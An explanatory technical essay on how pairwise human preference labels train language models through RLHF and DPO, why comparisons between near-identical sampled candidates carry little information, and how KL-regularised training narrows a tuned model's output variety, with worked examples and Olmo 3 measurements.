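# Why pairwise human feedback fails when the sampled candidates are too alike

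## How people's comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. In the most common form, a person reads a prompt and two responses that the model produced for it, and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and adjust the model to make the kinds of responses people picked more probable. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) says it works so well partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

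Each choice between two responses adds one label to the training data, but how much the choice reveals depends on the responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an experiment on selecting pairs. The prompt contains a remark that about a fifth of the water people take in comes from foods such as lettuce and melons. It asks whether the sentiment is negative or positive, and tells the model not to give reasons. One pair of sampled answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."; another was "positive" and "Neutral." Someone who chooses between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." can express at most a preference for one word over two. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral." bears on the task itself, because it shows whether a plain statement of fact counts as positive, and perhaps whether the model may step outside the two options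 in the prompt when neither fits.

### From a choice to a score

Training starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers so that it can answer questions. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For each prompt, developers sample several responses, called candidates, which together form the candidate pool. A person then compares candidates, and the record of which one the person preferred is a preference label. In much current work, another language model makes the comparisons instead.

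Studies have asked people to compare responses in different ways. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank four to nine responses. They split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two responses and answered on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Lambert points out that developers often reduce such grades to a win or loss before training.

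People do not always agree on the winner. The labelers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People do not always agree with themselves either: when ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 judgements three days later, they favoured the same response in 68% of them. The standard theory therefore treats a label as a draw from a probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

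$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores, the reward gap, matters. A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

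Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that returns a single number. For each label, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the loser 2 points above the winner, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is stronger. The loss depends only on the two scores and which response the person chose, not on why they chose it. A label comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." therefore pushes the two scores apart just as a label comparing "positive" with "Neutral." does.

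Comparisons within one candidate pool also overlap, since each response appears in several of them, so 36 comparisons of nine responses provide less information than 36 comparisons that each use new responses. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

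### From scores to a policy

With a reward model in hand, developers return to the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples a response, looks up its score and shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

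averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected score. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. For each response that the policy produces, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference; the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of these numbers. A large weight $\beta$ holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it free to chase reward.

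*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from responses similar to those that people compared, since the reward model's scores are accurate only for such responses. The penalty also preserves variety, which helps prevent mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few typical responses.

Rafailov and colleagues then found a way to leave out the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution,

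$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for a language model. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

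$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

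Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the reward model's score with the logarithm of how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability. It needs a file of labelled pairs and no sampling during training, so it takes little compute and is easy to run. Lambert reports that DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but many developers of leading models use it because it is simple. Both methods use the Bradley-Terry model and the same labels, so a poor set of pairs is a problem for both.

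### Where the candidates come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every possible next token, and the sampling program divides those numbers by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 they become about 0.67 and 0.33, and at temperature 0.5 about 0.94 and 0.06. The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the likeliest tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the most probable token every time, so two samples for the same prompt are identical.

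Candidates must therefore be sampled with some randomness, or there would be nothing to compare. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common temperatures for rejection sampling, a related procedure in which a reward model picks the best of ten to thirty or more candidates. Asghari and colleagues instead drew each token from the five most probable ones, so that the responses would differ enough for a choice to be informative. For the final evaluation, they always took the most probable token.

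Developers must also decide which model to sample from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model in training, though people who collect preferences use the term more loosely, for responses from the same family of models. Every model has its own habits of phrasing and typical mistakes, and labels on another model's responses may miss them. Lambert calls on-policy data particularly important for effective RLHF, but also describes a rival theory that the difference between the two responses matters more than their origin. Following that theory, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, took the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller relative. On-policy sampling has no such built-in difference, since both candidates come from one distribution.

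### Four ways for two candidates to be alike

"Too alike" can refer to the candidates' wording, meaning, or quality, or to what the reward model has left to learn from them. Candidates are often alike in one of these ways but not another, so a remedy for one kind of likeness can miss another.

Similarity in wording is the easiest kind to measure, because a program can count shared words, but it is a poor guide to similarity in meaning. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses the answers "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", which have only one word in common but mean the same thing. "Take this with food" and "Do not take this with food" share nearly every word but give opposite instructions.

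Researchers commonly compare the meanings of two answers by testing for entailment in both directions. The answers are equivalent if each implies the other, given the question. A language model trained to recognise entailment can use this test to sort a candidate pool into clusters. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes semantic entropy, a measure built on these clusters that is low when the answers concentrate on one meaning and high when they spread over several. Sixteen differently worded answers that all mean "Einstein" would have a semantic entropy of zero.

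Longer responses are harder to compare for meaning. Asghari and colleagues' second example is a question about the main reason for Executive Order 6102, a 1933 American order on gold hoarding. In the pair their method rated least informative, the responses were nearly identical, with "reason" in one where the other had "rationale". In the pair it rated most informative, both responses also reached the same conclusion, but one supported it with background on the gold standard and the Depression, while the other quoted the article. A filter that compared only conclusions would have discarded this pair.

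Two responses of almost equal quality are a near-tie, even if their content differs greatly. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One returned rhyming couplets about a fish with a hopeful view of its bowl, and the other wrote about a fish whose three-second memory makes every lap feel new. Neither poem is obviously better. Two responses that say almost the same thing in almost the same way, such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", are a near-duplicate pair. Near-duplicates are usually near-ties too, but the poems show that a near-tie can also involve very different responses. If a thousand readers split evenly over the poems, a developer learns that neither style is better on the whole, whereas the developer would learn almost nothing from an even split over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

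An even split over the poems is ambiguous. Every reader might be indifferent and pick at random because the form requires an answer, or half might firmly want rhyme and the other half firmly not want it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous two-way choices identify the overall direction of preference but cannot distinguish these cases. So two candidates can be alike in average quality even when no reader considers them equally good.

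The last kind of likeness depends on the reward model. Two answers may differ in wording, meaning and quality, yet comparing them adds no information if the reward model already predicts the outcome, as when a correct, polite answer is paired with a string of gibberish. A label is useful when it reduces epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove. Researchers often estimate this by training several reward models and measuring how far they disagree. Suppose ten reward models each give the rhyming poem a 50% chance of winning. They all predict a near-tie, and one more label will hardly change them. Now suppose that five give it 90% and five give it 10%. The average is still 50%, but a label would be evidence against half of them. Asghari and colleagues note that a pair's expected informativeness changes as labels come in, so even "positive" against "Neutral."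 would become less useful once the reward model had learnt which of them people prefer.

### The order of a collector's decisions

Someone collecting comparisons first chooses which model to sample, how many candidate responses to draw and at what temperature, and then which candidates to show. In the basic procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the collector samples only two responses and shows both, so the second choice doesn't arise. A pool of sixteen contains 120 possible pairs, and a collector who can afford one label per prompt must pick one of them. This choice matters because human labels are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as a small one.

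The main decisions in labelling are whether people may declare a tie and whether to keep the strength of their preference in the training data. The collector then trains the policy, through a reward model or by DPO, and decides whether to repeat the process. Some teams gather all their labels on outputs from the starting model and train once. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from the fine-tuned starting models and some from policies they had already trained with reinforcement learning, and noted that the cycle could continue indefinitely. Asghari and colleagues, in their fastest version, updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts. Each round changes the policy that supplies the candidates and the reward model that scores them, so the collector has to choose pairs again each round.

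## How much a single comparison can teach

Someone who can afford to label only one of 120 possible pairs has to estimate beforehand how much they would learn from each comparison. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is large when a small change in an unknown quantity would noticeably change the probability of the data. For the Bradley-Terry model, it is the product of how much the two responses differ and how uncertain the outcome is.

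### The information in one label

Suppose we describe each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, such as its length, its warmth and how many of its facts are right. Suppose also that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, with unknown weights $\theta$. Training a reward model then means estimating the weights. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that $y_1$ wins depends only on the reward gap, and so only on the feature difference $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. That probability is $p = \sigma(\theta^\top d)$.

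Let $h$ be 1 if the person picks $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the label's probability is $h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to the weights is $(h-p)\,d$. Each label therefore pulls the weights along $d$, and it pulls harder the more the outcome departs from the prediction. Fisher information is the average square of this pull at the true weights. Since $(h-p)^2$ averages to $p(1-p)$, one label carries

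$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\, d\, d^\top.$$

The outer product $d\,d^\top$ is a square table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $d_i d_j$. The information from each label adds to a total, and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) explain in *Reviving The Classics* that the inverse of this total approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. With one feature and $n$ labels on pairs that have the same difference $d$, the standard error of the weight is $1/\sqrt{n\,d^2\,p(1-p)}$.

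The product is zero when the features do not differ. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that comparing two identical alternatives gives no information. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." comes close to that. The training loss pushes those two scores apart as hard as it does any other pair with the same score gap, but the gradient on the weights is that push multiplied by $d$, which is tiny here.

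It also vanishes if the outcome is certain, because $p(1-p)$ is then zero however much the responses differ. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which gives little insight into the ability of either. A good pair therefore needs meaningfully different responses and an uncertain outcome. Several rules for selecting pairs start from this formula.

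### A worked example with one feature

Suppose a collector wants to estimate the weight of one feature with a standard error of 0.2, and the true weight is 2. If the responses in each pair differ by 1 on the feature, the reward gap is 2, the better response wins 88% of the time, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.105. The collector needs $1/(0.2^2 \times 0.105)$, or about 238 labels. The same calculation for other differences gives the following.

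| Feature difference | Reward gap | Better response wins | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.0025 | about 10,100 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | about 238 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.110 | about 228 |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0054 | about 4,660 |

When the difference falls from 1 to 0.1, the collector needs more than forty times as many labels, even though the outcome becomes almost as uncertain as it can be. The uncertainty factor more than doubles, from 0.105 to 0.248, but the squared difference falls a hundredfold.

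If anything, the row for a difference of 4 understates how many labels are needed. Among 4,660 such labels, the worse response would win only once or twice. There is about one chance in five that it would never win, and the estimated weight would then be infinite, because a larger weight always fits a perfect record better. Estimating the weight depends on seeing the worse response win sometimes, and at a difference of 1 it wins about 28 times in 238 labels.

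The information from one comparison is $(g/\theta)^2\,p(1-p)$, where $g$ is the reward gap. Setting its derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives $g \tanh(g/2) = 2$, so the best gap is about 2.4, and the better response wins about 92% of the time. This optimal gap is the same for any nonzero weight $\theta$; only the feature difference needed to reach it changes. Any gap between about 1.1 and 4.5 gives at least half the maximum information, which covers pairs where the better response wins 75% to 99% of the time. A collector who wants to know how much a single feature matters should therefore avoid near-ties, but can use a wide range of larger gaps.

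This assumes that the collector already knows roughly what the weight is and wants to refine it. A collector who does not know whether people like or dislike the feature can learn a lot from comparing very different candidates, because they cannot predict which one people will prefer. If the weight is either 2 or −2, one label at a difference of 4 identifies the sign with 99.97% confidence. At a difference of 1, the majority of three labels is right 96% of the time. At a difference of 0.1, it takes about 270 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

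Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a lower bound on the number of independent labels that any test needs to tell which of two responses is better. For a gap of 0.2 and at most a 5% chance of error, the bound is 82 labels. For small gaps, it grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the bound. Near-duplicates and very large contrasts are both poor for measuring a weight, but very large contrasts are excellent for finding its sign, which near-duplicates also do badly.

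### Near-ties between different responses

With several features, a reward gap of zero no longer implies a small feature difference. Return to the two goldfish poems, and suppose that readers value rhyme and invention equally, with a weight of 2 on each. One poem has one unit more rhyme and the other one unit more invention. The gap is zero, each poem wins half the time, and a label carries

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

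From about 100 labels on such pairs, the collector could estimate the difference between the two weights with a standard error of 0.2. Two versions of one poem that differ by only a tenth as much on each feature also split readers evenly, but the collector would need about 10,000 labels on them for the same precision.

Even the informative near-tie shows only how much readers value rhyme relative to invention. Readers who cared intensely about both would split the same way as readers who cared about neither. To learn how much the two features matter together, the collector needs pairs in which one poem has more of both. Each pair gives information only along the direction of its own $d$, so a collection needs pairs that differ in many ways as well as pairs that differ enough.

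Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, go further and argue that labels should go to near-ties. They aim to predict the right winner for every pair in a fixed set, so the exact size of a large gap is irrelevant. Suppose the estimated gap lies between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.3 and 0.5 for another. The first estimate is much less precise, but that pair's winner is already clear. They would label the second pair next, because either candidate could still win.

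Near-duplicates are still poor queries under their argument. Their calculation contains the same factor, $p(1-p)$ times the outer product of the feature difference, so a label on two almost identical responses adds almost no information. People can also settle the order of one pair by labeling a different pair. In the one-feature example, labels on pairs with a feature difference of 1 reveal the order of pairs with a difference of 0.1 far sooner than labels on those closer pairs would.

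Labels can also split evenly when one response is much better than the other. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to see, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. In Xing's model, attention multiplies the reward gap before a person chooses. If attention is $k$ and the probability of choosing the first response is $p$, a label carries $k^2 p(1-p)$ information about the gap, so halving attention on an evenly split pair leaves a quarter of the information. At zero attention and with no other bias, the labels are random and carry no information about the gap. Selecting pairs only because their predicted split is near 50% can therefore fill a dataset with pairs that nobody examined properly.

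### How often labels are correct

Many developers worry more about wrong labels than about information, and similar candidates produce many wrong labels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculate how many to expect. They assume that an annotator with skill $k$ picks the truly better response with probability $\sigma(k\,|\Delta r|)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. An annotator with zero skill chooses at random, and the probability of a correct choice approaches 1 as $k$ grows. They also assume that the quality of a model's responses to a prompt is normally distributed, and they average over random pairs of responses.

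The share of correct labels depends only on the product of squared skill and the variance in quality. The reported shares are about 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3% when the product is 1, 2, 4 and 10. These figures are consistent with using the variance of the difference in quality between two responses. The formula instead uses the variance for a single response, which is half as large, so the figures should be about 72.5%, 77.8%, 82.8% and 88.4%. On either reading, a tenfold increase in the product removes only about half of the errors.

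Careful annotators and varied candidates can substitute for each other because an annotator's sensitivity and the gap between candidates matter only through their product. Doubling the sensitivity has the same effect as doubling every gap. The information about a single weight peaks at a gap of 2.4, and an annotator who is twice as sensitive reaches an equally high peak at 1.2. A developer who cannot afford better annotators can look for candidates further apart, and one whose model produces only close candidates can pay for more careful reading. The substitution fails at the extreme, since no amount of care separates two identical responses.

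Sun and colleagues also used a simulation to test the effect of spread. They sampled ten responses per prompt and scored them with an existing reward model that stood in for human judgement. One dataset paired the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt, and another paired the best with the worst. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to help pick better responses, although comparing responses to different prompts fixed much of the problem. A greater worry for ordinary practice is that random pairs had an average gap similar to that of the middle-ranked pairs. The simulation made close pairs noisier by design, so it cannot show that people judge close pairs less consistently.

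In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 512 human-labeled pairs from a public dataset, used a reward model to estimate the gap between the two responses in each pair, and had GPT-4 judge every pair twelve times. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4's twelve verdicts all agreed on more than half of the pairs, and GPT-4 matched the original human label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, its verdicts all agreed on fewer than 40% of the pairs, and it matched the human label less than half the time.

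Lin and colleagues conclude that training data should have large and consistent gaps. In their theoretical argument, they judge a pair by how well one label stands in for the average of many labels on it, and a correct answer paired with gibberish is close to ideal by that standard. Under the information formula, such a pair teaches very little. In the worked example, labels at a difference of 4 are correct 99.97% of the time but carry about a twentieth of the information of labels at a difference of 1, of which 12% are wrong. Wrong labels at a moderate gap help show how large the gap is.

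Lin and colleagues nevertheless found that discarding small-gap pairs improved reward models built on three open language models. This is compatible with the formula. Near-duplicates have small gaps and carry almost no information, so dropping them loses little. Real labels on close pairs may also contain systematic errors that the Bradley-Terry model leaves out. But filtering by gap also discards pairs like the two poems.

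### The same cancellation in DPO

DPO uses no explicit list of features, but its loss has the same logistic form, and the difference between two gradients takes the place of $d$. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, write out the gradient for one pair token by token. In the notation used here it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1-p)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big],$$

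where $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters, $y_{w,t}$ is token $t$ of the winner, $y_{w,<t}$ is everything before it, and $p$ is the probability that DPO's current scores give to the winner. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $p$ is one half for every pair. The size of the first update then depends entirely on the bracket.

Both sums contain the same terms up to the point where the responses first differ, and these terms cancel. Suppose "Positive" is a single token that opens both "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.". Its terms cancel, and the remaining terms concern whether a full stop or the word "sentiment" should come next. The label therefore doesn't directly train the policy to prefer "Positive" to "Negative". If the responses are instead "positive" and "Neutral.", they differ from the first token, so the label bears directly on the classification.

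After the first difference, the same word follows different text in the two responses, so its terms in the two gradients are usually similar but not identical. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) finds that, in pairs that differ by a single token, the two responses' gradients align more closely the more similar tokens the responses share. If two gradients of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the squared length of their difference, and with it the information, is a hundredth of what it would be if they were perpendicular. *GAW-PO* (2026) notes that DPO can even lower the probability of the preferred response in such pairs.

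Part of the small update that remains can also go to irrelevant tokens. Fodeh and colleagues trained models to extract labelled records from patient messages and scientific texts, in a format full of brackets and field names. The tokens that determined whether a record was correct made up only 20.0% of the output for the patient messages and 13.4% for the scientific texts. Once two records diverge, the contributions from later brackets and field names no longer cancel exactly, so part of the update falls on these tokens even though they didn't affect the preference.

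Still, similarity between two responses can help if they differ in the way that matters. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a score for DPO pairs that is high when the responses have many desired differences and few differences overall. This fits the one-direction limit described above, because if the winner is more accurate, longer and more polite, one label cannot show which of these the person cared about. The label is much less ambiguous for "Take this with food" and "Do not take this with food", which differ only in whether to take the medicine with food.

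### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes the reward is linear in known features, but a language model learns its features during training. Shen and colleagues apply the formula to the last layer of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and they suspect this works because those inputs are already close to linear features of quality. If the model gives two responses the same features, their difference is zero and the formula assigns the pair zero value, even if a person would immediately see that one of them is dangerous. The formula also requires $p$, which depends on the unknown weights, so in practice whoever collects the comparisons has to use the current reward model's prediction.

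The assumption that noise is logistic matters less. Sun and colleagues show that the logistic model follows if each response has a fixed quality, each annotator misjudges it by some personal amount, and the difference between the two misjudgements has a logistic distribution. If the misjudgements are normally distributed instead, the most informative pair is one in which the better response wins about 94% of the time, compared with 92% in the worked example.

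A larger problem arises if annotators' attention varies from pair to pair. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, in descending order of true quality. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because the flaw in C is obvious next to B. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But if people compare each pair 100 times, B wins 128 times and A only 120, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, and more labels of the same kind would only make this mistake more certain.

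Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. Giving each model a single score cannot reproduce about 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically clear but small, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could also have produced it.

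The information from separate labels can be added up only if the labels are independent. The 36 comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues drew from one ranking of nine responses are not independent, and neither are a hundred labels from one annotator who always dislikes bullet points. In both cases the sum overstates what the collector has learnt, so the label counts in the worked example would be too low.

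## Why a tuned model's answers come out alike

A label is more informative when the two responses differ, but a collector can only label what the model produces. Two samples from a tuned model often give the same answer in slightly different words, mainly because of mode collapse. Researchers attribute the collapse to the training objective, annotators' preferences, and the example answers a model learns from before any comparisons are made, and all three can contribute at once. In one family of open models that researchers measured at every training stage, the example answers caused much of the collapse.

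### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and a share $p$ of people prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these choices exactly scores A above B by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds of A become

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

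Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result for both RLHF and DPO. They say $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's odds of preferring one answer to another to a power between 10 and 100.

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the odds in favor of A are 1.5 to 1. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the tuned policy's odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it produces A about 98% of the time. The probability that two independent samples match is then $0.983^2 + 0.017^2$, or about 97%. Training therefore cuts the share of sampled pairs that contain both A and B from half to about one in thirty.

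| Share who prefer A | $\beta$ | Tuned policy produces A | Two samples coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 51% | 0.1 | 60% | 52% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 88% | 79% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 98% | 97% |
| 51% | 0.01 | 98% | 96% |

Slocum and colleagues attribute the similarity of a tuned model's answers to the KL penalty, even though the penalty is meant to hold the policy near its more varied starting point. They argue that the penalty's weight, $\beta$, controls both how strongly variety is rewarded and how closely the policy is tied to the reference model, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model learn also reduces variety.

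Some sharpening is useful. If A is correct and the 40% of raters who chose B were careless, a policy that produces A 98% of the time does what a majority vote would do. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, in which raters disagree 37% of the time and much of the disagreement is probably noise. But the policy would still produce A 98% of the time if 40% of readers really did prefer the other goldfish poem.

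In theory, an exact tie leaves the reference odds unchanged, but developers have to estimate the gap from a limited number of labels. With 100 labels on two equally good responses, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.2. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, an error that large multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7, so one response gets 88% of the probability because of chance in the labels. A real reward model pools labels across prompts, which should reduce the noise, but dividing by $\beta$ magnifies whatever noise remains.

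Training may stop well short of the optimum described above. To see which way real training moves, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, took multiple-choice questions on which cultural values conflict, such as individual choice and loyalty to the group, and trained models towards one side by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. The trained side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers, even on topics absent from the training data, and more so with longer training or a weaker KL penalty. The models also became worse at arguing the other side when asked to. In most of these runs every preference label favoured the same side, so the experiment confirms the pressure towards one answer but gives less evidence about whether a slim majority would have the same effect.

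### What happens among equally good answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective itself defines a narrow target, so even an algorithm that optimises it perfectly will produce collapse. With a KL penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.001, a lead of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by about 22,000.

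When two kinds of answer earn equal rewards, the penalised objective preserves whatever imbalance the reference model had between them, so the rarer kind stays rare. If a reference model writes a rhyming poem nine times out of ten, and rhyming and unrhymed poems earn the same reward, the optimal policy also rhymes nine times out of ten, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and claim that maximising expected reward narrows a policy even among equally good answers. They treat each complete answer $i$ as a single option with probability $p_i$ and follow the policy during training, without a KL penalty. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

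$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the policy's current average. Suppose two correct answers with reward 1 have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer with reward 0 has the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the first product is 0.10 and the second 0.06, so the more common answer pulls ahead merely because it was more common.

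Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. In their simplest test, a grid with four equally rewarding regions, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm put most of its probability on one region despite a bonus for variety. This rich-get-richer effect weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages then shrink towards zero. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers back towards the reference model's, which is why GX-Chen and colleagues reach a different conclusion about ties. The effect therefore matters most for developers who train without the penalty, as Olmo 3's developers did.

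Ties in quality may not even be ties in the labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper best known for a prompting remedy, propose that people prefer text that feels familiar. They model the reward as true quality plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where the reference model's probability stands in for how typical the text is. Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

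$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ sharpens the reference distribution, much as a lower temperature would. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and a joke that the reference model produces twice as often as an equally funny one becomes four times as likely in the tuned model.

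Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

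The association is clear, but it is not necessarily a bias. Correctness is only part of quality, and predictable text may also be clearer, in which case the raters were rewarding something useful. We also cannot insert 0.57 into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole response. For someone collecting comparisons, the reason raters prefer typical text hardly matters, because training on their choices makes the next samples more typical either way.

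### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The causes so far all act through preferences or rewards, but a model may lose most of its variety earlier, when developers fine-tune it on example answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could check this with Olmo 3 because its developers released a copy of the model after every training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and mathematics. To measure variety in meaning, they converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaged the distances between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt.

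The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

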